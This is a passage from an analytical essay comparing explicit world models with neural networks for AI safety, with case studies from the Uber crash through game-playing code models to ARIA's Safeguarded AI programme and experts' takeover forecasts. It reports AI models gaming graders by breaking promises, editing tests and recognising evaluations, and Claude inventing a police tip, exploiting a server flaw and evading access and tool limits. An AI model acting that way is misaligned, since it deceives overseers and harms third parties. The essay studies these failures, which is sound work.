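After the crash, the modular design let investigators find out which class the system had assigned, which path it had predicted and which plan it had chosen at each moment, and so locate the step at which the information was lost. An end-to-end network would have left them with no predicted path to check. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber claimed to the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

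Both learned and explicit components probably contributed to this failure. Object classifiers in self-driving cars are usually neural networks trained on labelled data, so the unstable labels probably came from a learned component. The reset of the tracking history and the assumption about crossings look like engineers' choices. There were also causes outside the software. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and the unit testing the cars had no formal safety plan.

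### Listening for nuclear tests

NET-VISA is an explicit probabilistic model that has done well at analysing signals from the worldwide network of sensors built to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes it as an open-universe model, meaning that it does not fix in advance how many things exist. It has to infer how many earthquakes and explosions occurred, as well as where and when.

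NET-VISA's model contains a prior for where seismic events happen, a description of how their waves travel through the earth, and the probability that each station will detect them. It also describes false detections, where a station reports a wave that no event caused. NET-VISA searches for the set of events that best explains all the reports.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five stations are in range of a possible event. If the event happened, each station had a 60% chance of reporting a wave at the expected time. If it didn't, each had a 1% chance of a false detection at that time. Three stations report a wave. The other two don't, which is evidence against the event because each would probably have detected a real one. Together, these results are (0.6/0.01)³ × (0.4/0.99)², or about 35,000, times as probable if the event happened. With a prior of one in 100,000, the posterior is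 only 26%. If one of the two silent stations had also reported a wave, the posterior would be 98%.

In its developers' tests, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use, and it found some that human analysts had overlooked. Other researchers reached a similar conclusion using one Chinese and two international earthquake bulletins as references. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* found NET-VISA generally better than the older method for a sparse global network, though it missed some events that the older method detected.

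An explicit prior could cause such misses. Suppose the event in the example is in a region with no recorded earthquakes, and the prior is one in ten million. Four matching reports would then produce a posterior of only 34%. A country planning a secret test might well choose such a region. But engineers can see this problem in the prior and correct it, for instance by setting a minimum probability for every place on Earth.

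The task suits an explicit model unusually well. Scientists already understood how seismic waves travel, the relevant objects are events, waves and stations, and there are decades of records for estimating the probabilities. NET-VISA also takes no actions, so its success is little evidence about whether a structured agent would hack its reward. Human analysts check its results and have used its bulletin alongside the older method's. Even so, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) was still describing progress towards routine use in June 2023, although the project began in 2009.

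### A language model that follows its grader

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers can't tell them apart by their good test scores.

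In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it. They had to include the leadership's opposing preference because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that everyone shared it.

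Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports these rates of broken promises.

| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
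|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. In coding tasks where the only conflict was over style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader more often as training went on, although the increase was uncertain in some tasks.

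Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing the tests for their code. In one coding test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the late version's honesty, because the two copies were identical except for the documents they were trained on. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change is weaker, since it comes from a single training run. Training on the documents may also have altered the models in unintended ways. Both copies of the early version broke far fewer promises than that version had before this training, perhaps because so many documents mentioned honesty. The method also can't show whether the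 grader's approval is a model's final goal or a means of protecting some other goal.

Reading only the models' written reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, the two versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. Some models also recognised such tests. One decided to follow the user's wishes because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so its good behaviour is as hard to interpret as that of Ofria's programs.

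### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident and others from the company's testing and internal work. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

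Claude's task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Philadelphia police said the tip had been marked as spam and never reached an investigator. They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

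Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The list was a small safety specification in plain English, and it had a gap like the one in GenProg's sorting tests. A structured agent with the same list could have made the same mistake. To avoid it, the agent would have needed either a rule against false statements or both a world model that predicted what a police department does with a tip and a utility function that counted the harm.

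The gap explains why nothing stopped the submission, but not why Claude made up a sighting when it could have picked a harmless task or left the form blank. Investigators could have read an explicit planner's scores for those alternatives, but with Claude they would have to rerun the episode with changes and see which changes mattered.

Anthropic had used that method on earlier and more serious incidents, in which models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. Anthropic reported that the model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. By the time Anthropic published the October report, it had suspended live internet access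 for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### How far investigators could trace each cause

The cases differ in what people could look up after the failure and in what they had to find out by experiment.

| Case | Cause that people established | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | H59 added its name to other rules' discoveries | Whether other rules could cheat in some new way |
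| Evolved repairs | The exact code that exploited each test | Which loopholes the tests still had |
| Uber crash | Changing labels, a lost tracking history and no allowance for crossing elsewhere | Why the classifier's labels were unstable |
| o3 training run | Beliefs about the grader changed how often the model broke promises | How the weights produce this, and whether approval is the final goal |
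| False police tip | The instructions allowed form submissions | Why the model invented a sighting |

In the explicit systems, people traced the failure to a particular rule, line or module, and could then change it. In the Uber car, the failure was harder to trace within the classifier, which was probably the learned component. In the language models, researchers could show that a belief or an instruction had an effect, but they couldn't identify the part of the network responsible.

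One advantage of networks in such investigations is that researchers can copy a model and rerun it thousands of times with a single change. Højmark and colleagues established a cause this way without reading any weights. But each experiment tests only an explanation that somebody has thought of. To test the three coding styles on every pair of authorities, Højmark's team had to train 36 altered copies of o3 for each stage of training they examined, whereas Lenat's team only needed to watch one rule.

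## Capability comparisons and the choices research programmes made

The benefit of an explicit design depends partly on how far it lags in capability, because an agent that is easy to correct does little good if nobody uses it. Suppose a structured delivery robot has a tenth as many accidents as a neural one, but makes so many fewer deliveries that only 5% of building owners buy it. If the other owners use the neural robot, accidents across all the buildings fall by 4.5%. A check that only halves the neural robot's accidents, but is cheap enough for every owner to install, would cut them by 50%. Governments could ban the riskier robot, but they would have to agree to give up whatever it does better.

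### Where the gap comes from

One source of the gap is the amount of computation that exact Bayesian inference requires. The robot's posterior took three lines of arithmetic because only one fact was hidden. In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, a player who has seen her own card has five possibilities to consider for her opponent's. In gin rummy, she can see eleven cards at the start and her opponent holds ten of the other 41, so there are about 1.1 billion possible hands. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially in the worst case.

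Crude simulation has the same problem. Running the door program many times and discarding the runs that don't match the sensor works well for one door. With 20 doors, only about one run in 77,000 would match a typical set of readings, and with 100 doors, fewer than one in 10²⁴ would. A better algorithm can handle the doors one at a time if they are independent, but if the caretaker's habits link them, it needs some other shortcut, and people have to find a good one for each kind of model.

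Searching for programs takes a lot of computation for a similar reason. If a modelling language offers 20 options at each step, it contains about 10 trillion ten-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need four months to try them all, and more than three trillion years to try all the twenty-step programs. Designers can shrink the search by restricting the language, as they did for EMPA, or by using a system that is good at guessing which programs are promising, the best of which are now language models.

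Perception is another weakness of explicit models. The Schema Network and EMPA received lists of objects as input, and CGWM used a neural network to turn images into facts. Before an explicit model can reason about the objects in a camera image, something has to identify them, and neural networks do that far better than handwritten rules.

The last source of the gap is the breadth of everyday knowledge. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, spent most of his later career on this problem. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal logical language. Its staff entered facts, such as that people stay dead once they die, and rules for drawing conclusions from them. By the late 2010s, Cyc contained over 20 million rules and facts and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. Businesses used it for specialised tasks, but it never acquired the general competence Lenat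 had hoped for.

Cyc is the closest thing to a test of Byrnes's remark that programmers can't type in every fact like "tires are black". Its programmers typed in a great many facts, and anyone who knew Cyc's language could read each one, but there were always more to add. Drawing conclusions from millions of rules was also so slow that Cyc's engineers had to build many special-purpose reasoning programs. The project is strong evidence against writing a general world model by hand, but much weaker evidence against having a machine write one, because for most of Cyc's history no machine could turn ordinary language into good code.

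### Tenenbaum's case for small models made to order

Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who helped create the handwriting learner, argues that such machines now exist. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) proposes using language models to translate language into probabilistic programs and recall relevant knowledge, while the programs do the reasoning. Tenenbaum agrees that one enormous symbolic model of the world would be unworkable. He suggests writing a small model for each question and then discarding it, an idea his colleague Tyler Brooke-Wilson first proposed.

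The prototype answers questions about sports matches. For example, someone might say that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and ask how hard Sam tried. A language model first turns the result and the question into fragments of code. It writes down in English what might matter, such as that athletes differ in strength and that stronger ones may put in more effort. It uses these notes to write a probabilistic program, and ordinary Bayesian inference produces the answer. If someone mentions that Kay barely slept, the system adds a variable for tiredness and links it to performance. On questions with unexpected details like this, its answers were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

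In an earlier experiment, a language model turned descriptions of blocks on a table, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", into code for a physics simulation. The simulation then predicted whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table. Its predictions matched people's judgments almost as well as the predictions of a similar system that worked from pictures.

These results are promising, but they cover a very small range of questions. Tenenbaum says the approach is "not nearly as far along as the industry scaling route", and that people wrote at least part of the world model in every area where such models predict human reasoning well. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes the prototype as a proof of concept. The experiments measured how closely the system's answers matched people's, not how well it could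 do a job. Tenenbaum's examples of uneven performance by language models are also dated. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on a hard high-school mathematics contest but got less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. That is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Made-to-order models would ease Byrnes's worry about size, since a person can read a twenty-line program. But the language model's weights determine which variables the program includes. If the program for a doorway leaves out the dog, every line may be correct and every variable clearly named, and a reader would notice the omission only by thinking of the dog independently. A robot that writes a new program at every door would also produce far more code than anyone could review.

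### Ten games written as code

Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a hybrid of this kind on two-player games. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of each game in English and records of five matches played with random moves. Gemini wrote a Python program that determines the legal moves, the effect of each move, what each player can see, and when the game ends. Automatic tests compared the program with the recorded matches and sent any errors back to Gemini to fix. A standard planning algorithm then used the finished program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

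The hybrid played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves and had the same rules and records. The hybrid matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, four of which the researchers had invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them before. In the five games without hidden information, including backgammon and a variant of chess, the hybrid won every match-up. It also played about as well as a planner that used the game's true code.

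Games with hidden information were harder. For these, Gemini also had to write a function that guesses the hidden facts, such as an opponent's cards, from what a player has seen. The table shows how the programs performed on new test games.

| Game | Moves predicted correctly | Guesses consistent with what the player saw | Calls to Gemini while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
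| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500, the limit |

For gin rummy, the paper's text gives slightly different figures, 79% and 52%. The researchers suspect that the game's multi-stage scoring was too complicated for Gemini to capture from a few examples. The hybrid still beat Gemini at gin rummy, but only because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited. Hand of war was the only game in which Gemini did better than the hybrid.

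The programs in the table had an advantage because the training records revealed the hidden cards after each game. When the researchers withheld this information, the share of consistent guesses fell to 67% in Bargaining and below 10% in gin rummy, but the hybrid's game results did not fall much.

Like the test that Curtis and colleagues ran, these tests are weak because they accept any guess that could be true, however unlikely. A function that always guessed that the opponent held the weakest possible hand could pass, so a program can get a perfect score for inference without producing a usable posterior.

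The results are good evidence that a 2025 language model played better with an explicit model and a planner than on its own. They don't show that explicit models can be built without large networks, because a large network wrote every program. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce this dependence by training a language model with only 3 billion weights to write game programs. The small model got better at writing valid programs, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

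Other researchers have taken code models beyond board and card games. *Mind-Studio* (2026) writes programs for Atari games in which the player can't see everything that matters. In one game, it scored 48.7% on a measure of prediction accuracy, compared with 0.3% for the earlier system PoE-World. A planner that relied on the program would still often be wrong.

### Accurate models that lose

A model can also predict almost everything correctly and still be bad for planning. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a small board game that has a special tiebreak rule. The rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program that left out the rule could pass every test on recorded random play, and it was at least 98% accurate on the positions its own planner considered. But that planner scored only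 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% for a planner using the true rules.

The expected harm from a rule that the tests miss is

harm = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

where c is the cost of not knowing the rule, r is the chance that a random game triggers it, and N is the number of games tested. Suppose a fire alarm changes how a building's doors work, and this affects one delivery in 10,000. A record of 1,000 deliveries has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The robot's owners would need about 30,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

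A few examples may not be enough for a model to infer a rule. Models from the GPT-5 family were good at translating rules into code, but when Aguilar Martín withheld the tiebreak rule from the instructions, they never worked it out from examples, even when he chose examples that showed it. That is discouraging for program induction, which depends on discovering rules. But the study covered only a few games and one family of models, and the models had no chance to experiment. Rodionov found that agents built on similar models have worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things.

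Better testing can help a lot. In another game, a program with faulty beliefs about hidden facts passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault. Engineers should therefore test a world model on the situations its planner will seek out. This is easy when a trusted player exists, but much harder in a new building.

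A program that models a social situation can run perfectly and still describe the wrong situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on turning written scenarios into formal games. Where reference answers were available, 134 of 135 programs passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 of those had exactly the structure the researchers intended. Some of the others may have been reasonable alternatives, since a written scenario often has several sensible formal versions. But a planner may choose a different action depending on which version it uses, so someone has to read the model and decide whether it describes the right problem.

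### What general networks do at the end of 2026

The programs in these experiments play board games, card games and Atari games. Over the same period, general networks have taken on much larger jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. AI wrote most of the new code at the company that He and colleagues studied, and frontier models have reached near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

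Even Opus 4.6 is several releases old. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

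General networks still have limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But a purely explicit system could not even attempt these tasks, because no such system can read a vague request, search for sources and write up the answer.

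No benchmark measures this capability gap with a single number. The gap is very large if the explicit system has to perceive, learn and act without a large network. If a large network writes the explicit model, the gap can disappear, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, but people then have to rely on an uninterpretable network to write it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme shows how people who favoured explicit models responded to this gap. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, gave it £59 million to develop the Guaranteed Safe AI approach. Its director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper on that approach. Under the original plan, some teams would build tools for writing world models and proofs, others would train AI systems to use the tools, and others would apply the results to physical systems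 such as power grids.

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Show that AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it | Reduce the risks from advanced AI |
| November 2025 | Cancel the dedicated machine-learning effort | General models would soon have most of the needed abilities anyway |
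| Early 2026 | Cancel the next funding call for physical systems and concentrate on cybersecurity | AI had advanced faster than expected, and companies had released risky models openly |
| May 2026 | Publish a new thesis that moves £18 million from machine learning to tools | Faster progress, and less chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers |

Dalrymple described the November decision in an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said applications were about to close when he told colleagues the programme would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations.

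This is better evidence than an opinion survey, because the people involved gave up part of their own plan after concluding that a specialist team could not add much to what large companies were already building. They moved the money to tools for writing explicit models, so they had not concluded that such models were useless. But this was one decision by a few people, based on a forecast.

Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director when Dalrymple became an adviser, describes in *Safeguarded AI* what the programme is still building. It runs until the end of 2027. Its researchers are developing a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physics and chance, and a database that accepts a new claim only with a valid proof. They are also working on runtime monitors, and on ways for a small team to write specifications, look for hidden assumptions and oversee many AI agents.

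According to the website of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, eight new projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Earlier projects on physical systems will run to completion. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

Cybersecurity suits the approach because software is much easier to model than the physical world, but the change makes the programme less relevant to the original question. A firewall proven to work would protect people from some AI attacks, but it wouldn't make the attacking AI better aligned. The tools also depend on AI agents that people can direct, and Ammann's thesis lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

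### Dalrymple's change of view

Dalrymple now thinks trained networks are much less dangerous than he once did. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said that his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen from somewhere between 70% and 80% in 2022 to under 5%. In a written discussion that Vals records in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Dalrymple put the risk at 5–8% and still called it unacceptable.

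He still believes explicit world models could work. In the interview he described a powerful AI kept in a sealed container and given only problems with a single best answer, so that it has no freedom to hide anything in its reply. People would check the answer against an explicit scientific model. He guessed that 5 to 12% of the economy consists of tasks people could specify this precisely. If that is roughly right, the safest version of the approach would give up about nine-tenths of what AI could do. He thinks governments and companies won't accept that, partly because China is trying to make its own advanced chips and neither side can count on the other to slow down.

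His optimism comes from the networks themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go without human examples, had convinced him that AI could become powerful without acquiring human values. But language models start from human writing, which he thinks gives them a fairly good idea of what goodness is. He also cites experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it then praised Hitler. He argues that if bad behaviour in one area spreads to others, good behaviour should spread too. And he expects companies to correct badly behaved models because customers won't buy them.

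The experiments on insecure code are evidence that a model's traits are linked, but they don't show that good traits will survive training for high scores. Dalrymple accepts that such training can do damage. He called OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and blamed too much reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 followed its grader more than an early one did. Dalrymple's argument therefore depends on companies limiting this kind of training or replacing its graders with wiser ones.

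He also expects groups of AIs to keep one another in check. If each of 20 AIs has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against people on a given day, and they do so independently, the chance that a majority will is about 10⁻²⁸. But like the delivery robot's two sensor readings, the AIs may not fail independently. If a shared flaw makes all 20 turn at once, the chance is one in 1,000 each day, or about once every three years. When his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether copies of one model might fail together, Dalrymple answered that different instructions would probably provide enough variety, and that different model weights would help too.

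Much of his confidence comes from long conversations with each new model, in which he looks for signs of wisdom. He first found them in 2025, in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. He said this evidence was too personal to pass on, and that "it would be wrong for you, the listener, to update" on his conviction. That is good advice. He also mentioned that most models now recognise his name, so they may be able to infer what he hopes to hear, which is another reason not to rely on his conviction.

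### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who worked on eliciting latent knowledge and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has reached a much more pessimistic view. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 (reported in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia) by claiming that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

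He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. He also said that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they predict the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good behaviour in a test or a friendly conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act when it has real power.

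Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year. It is at least twice the figure Dalrymple gave in the interview for AI catastrophe as a whole, although they may be counting different outcomes. Dalrymple thinks it would be a mistake for humans to keep control of most of the distant future, so he might not object to every outcome that Christiano would call a takeover.

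Their disagreement is a good reason to give both estimates little weight. Both men have studied the problem for years and know the current models well, but neither has a checkable record of similar forecasts. Neither estimate compares trained networks with explicit systems of equal ability, since no such explicit systems exist. Christiano's pessimism about networks is therefore not an endorsement of probabilistic programs, and his earlier work found that reading an AI's beliefs was just as hard for an unlabelled Bayes net. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution.
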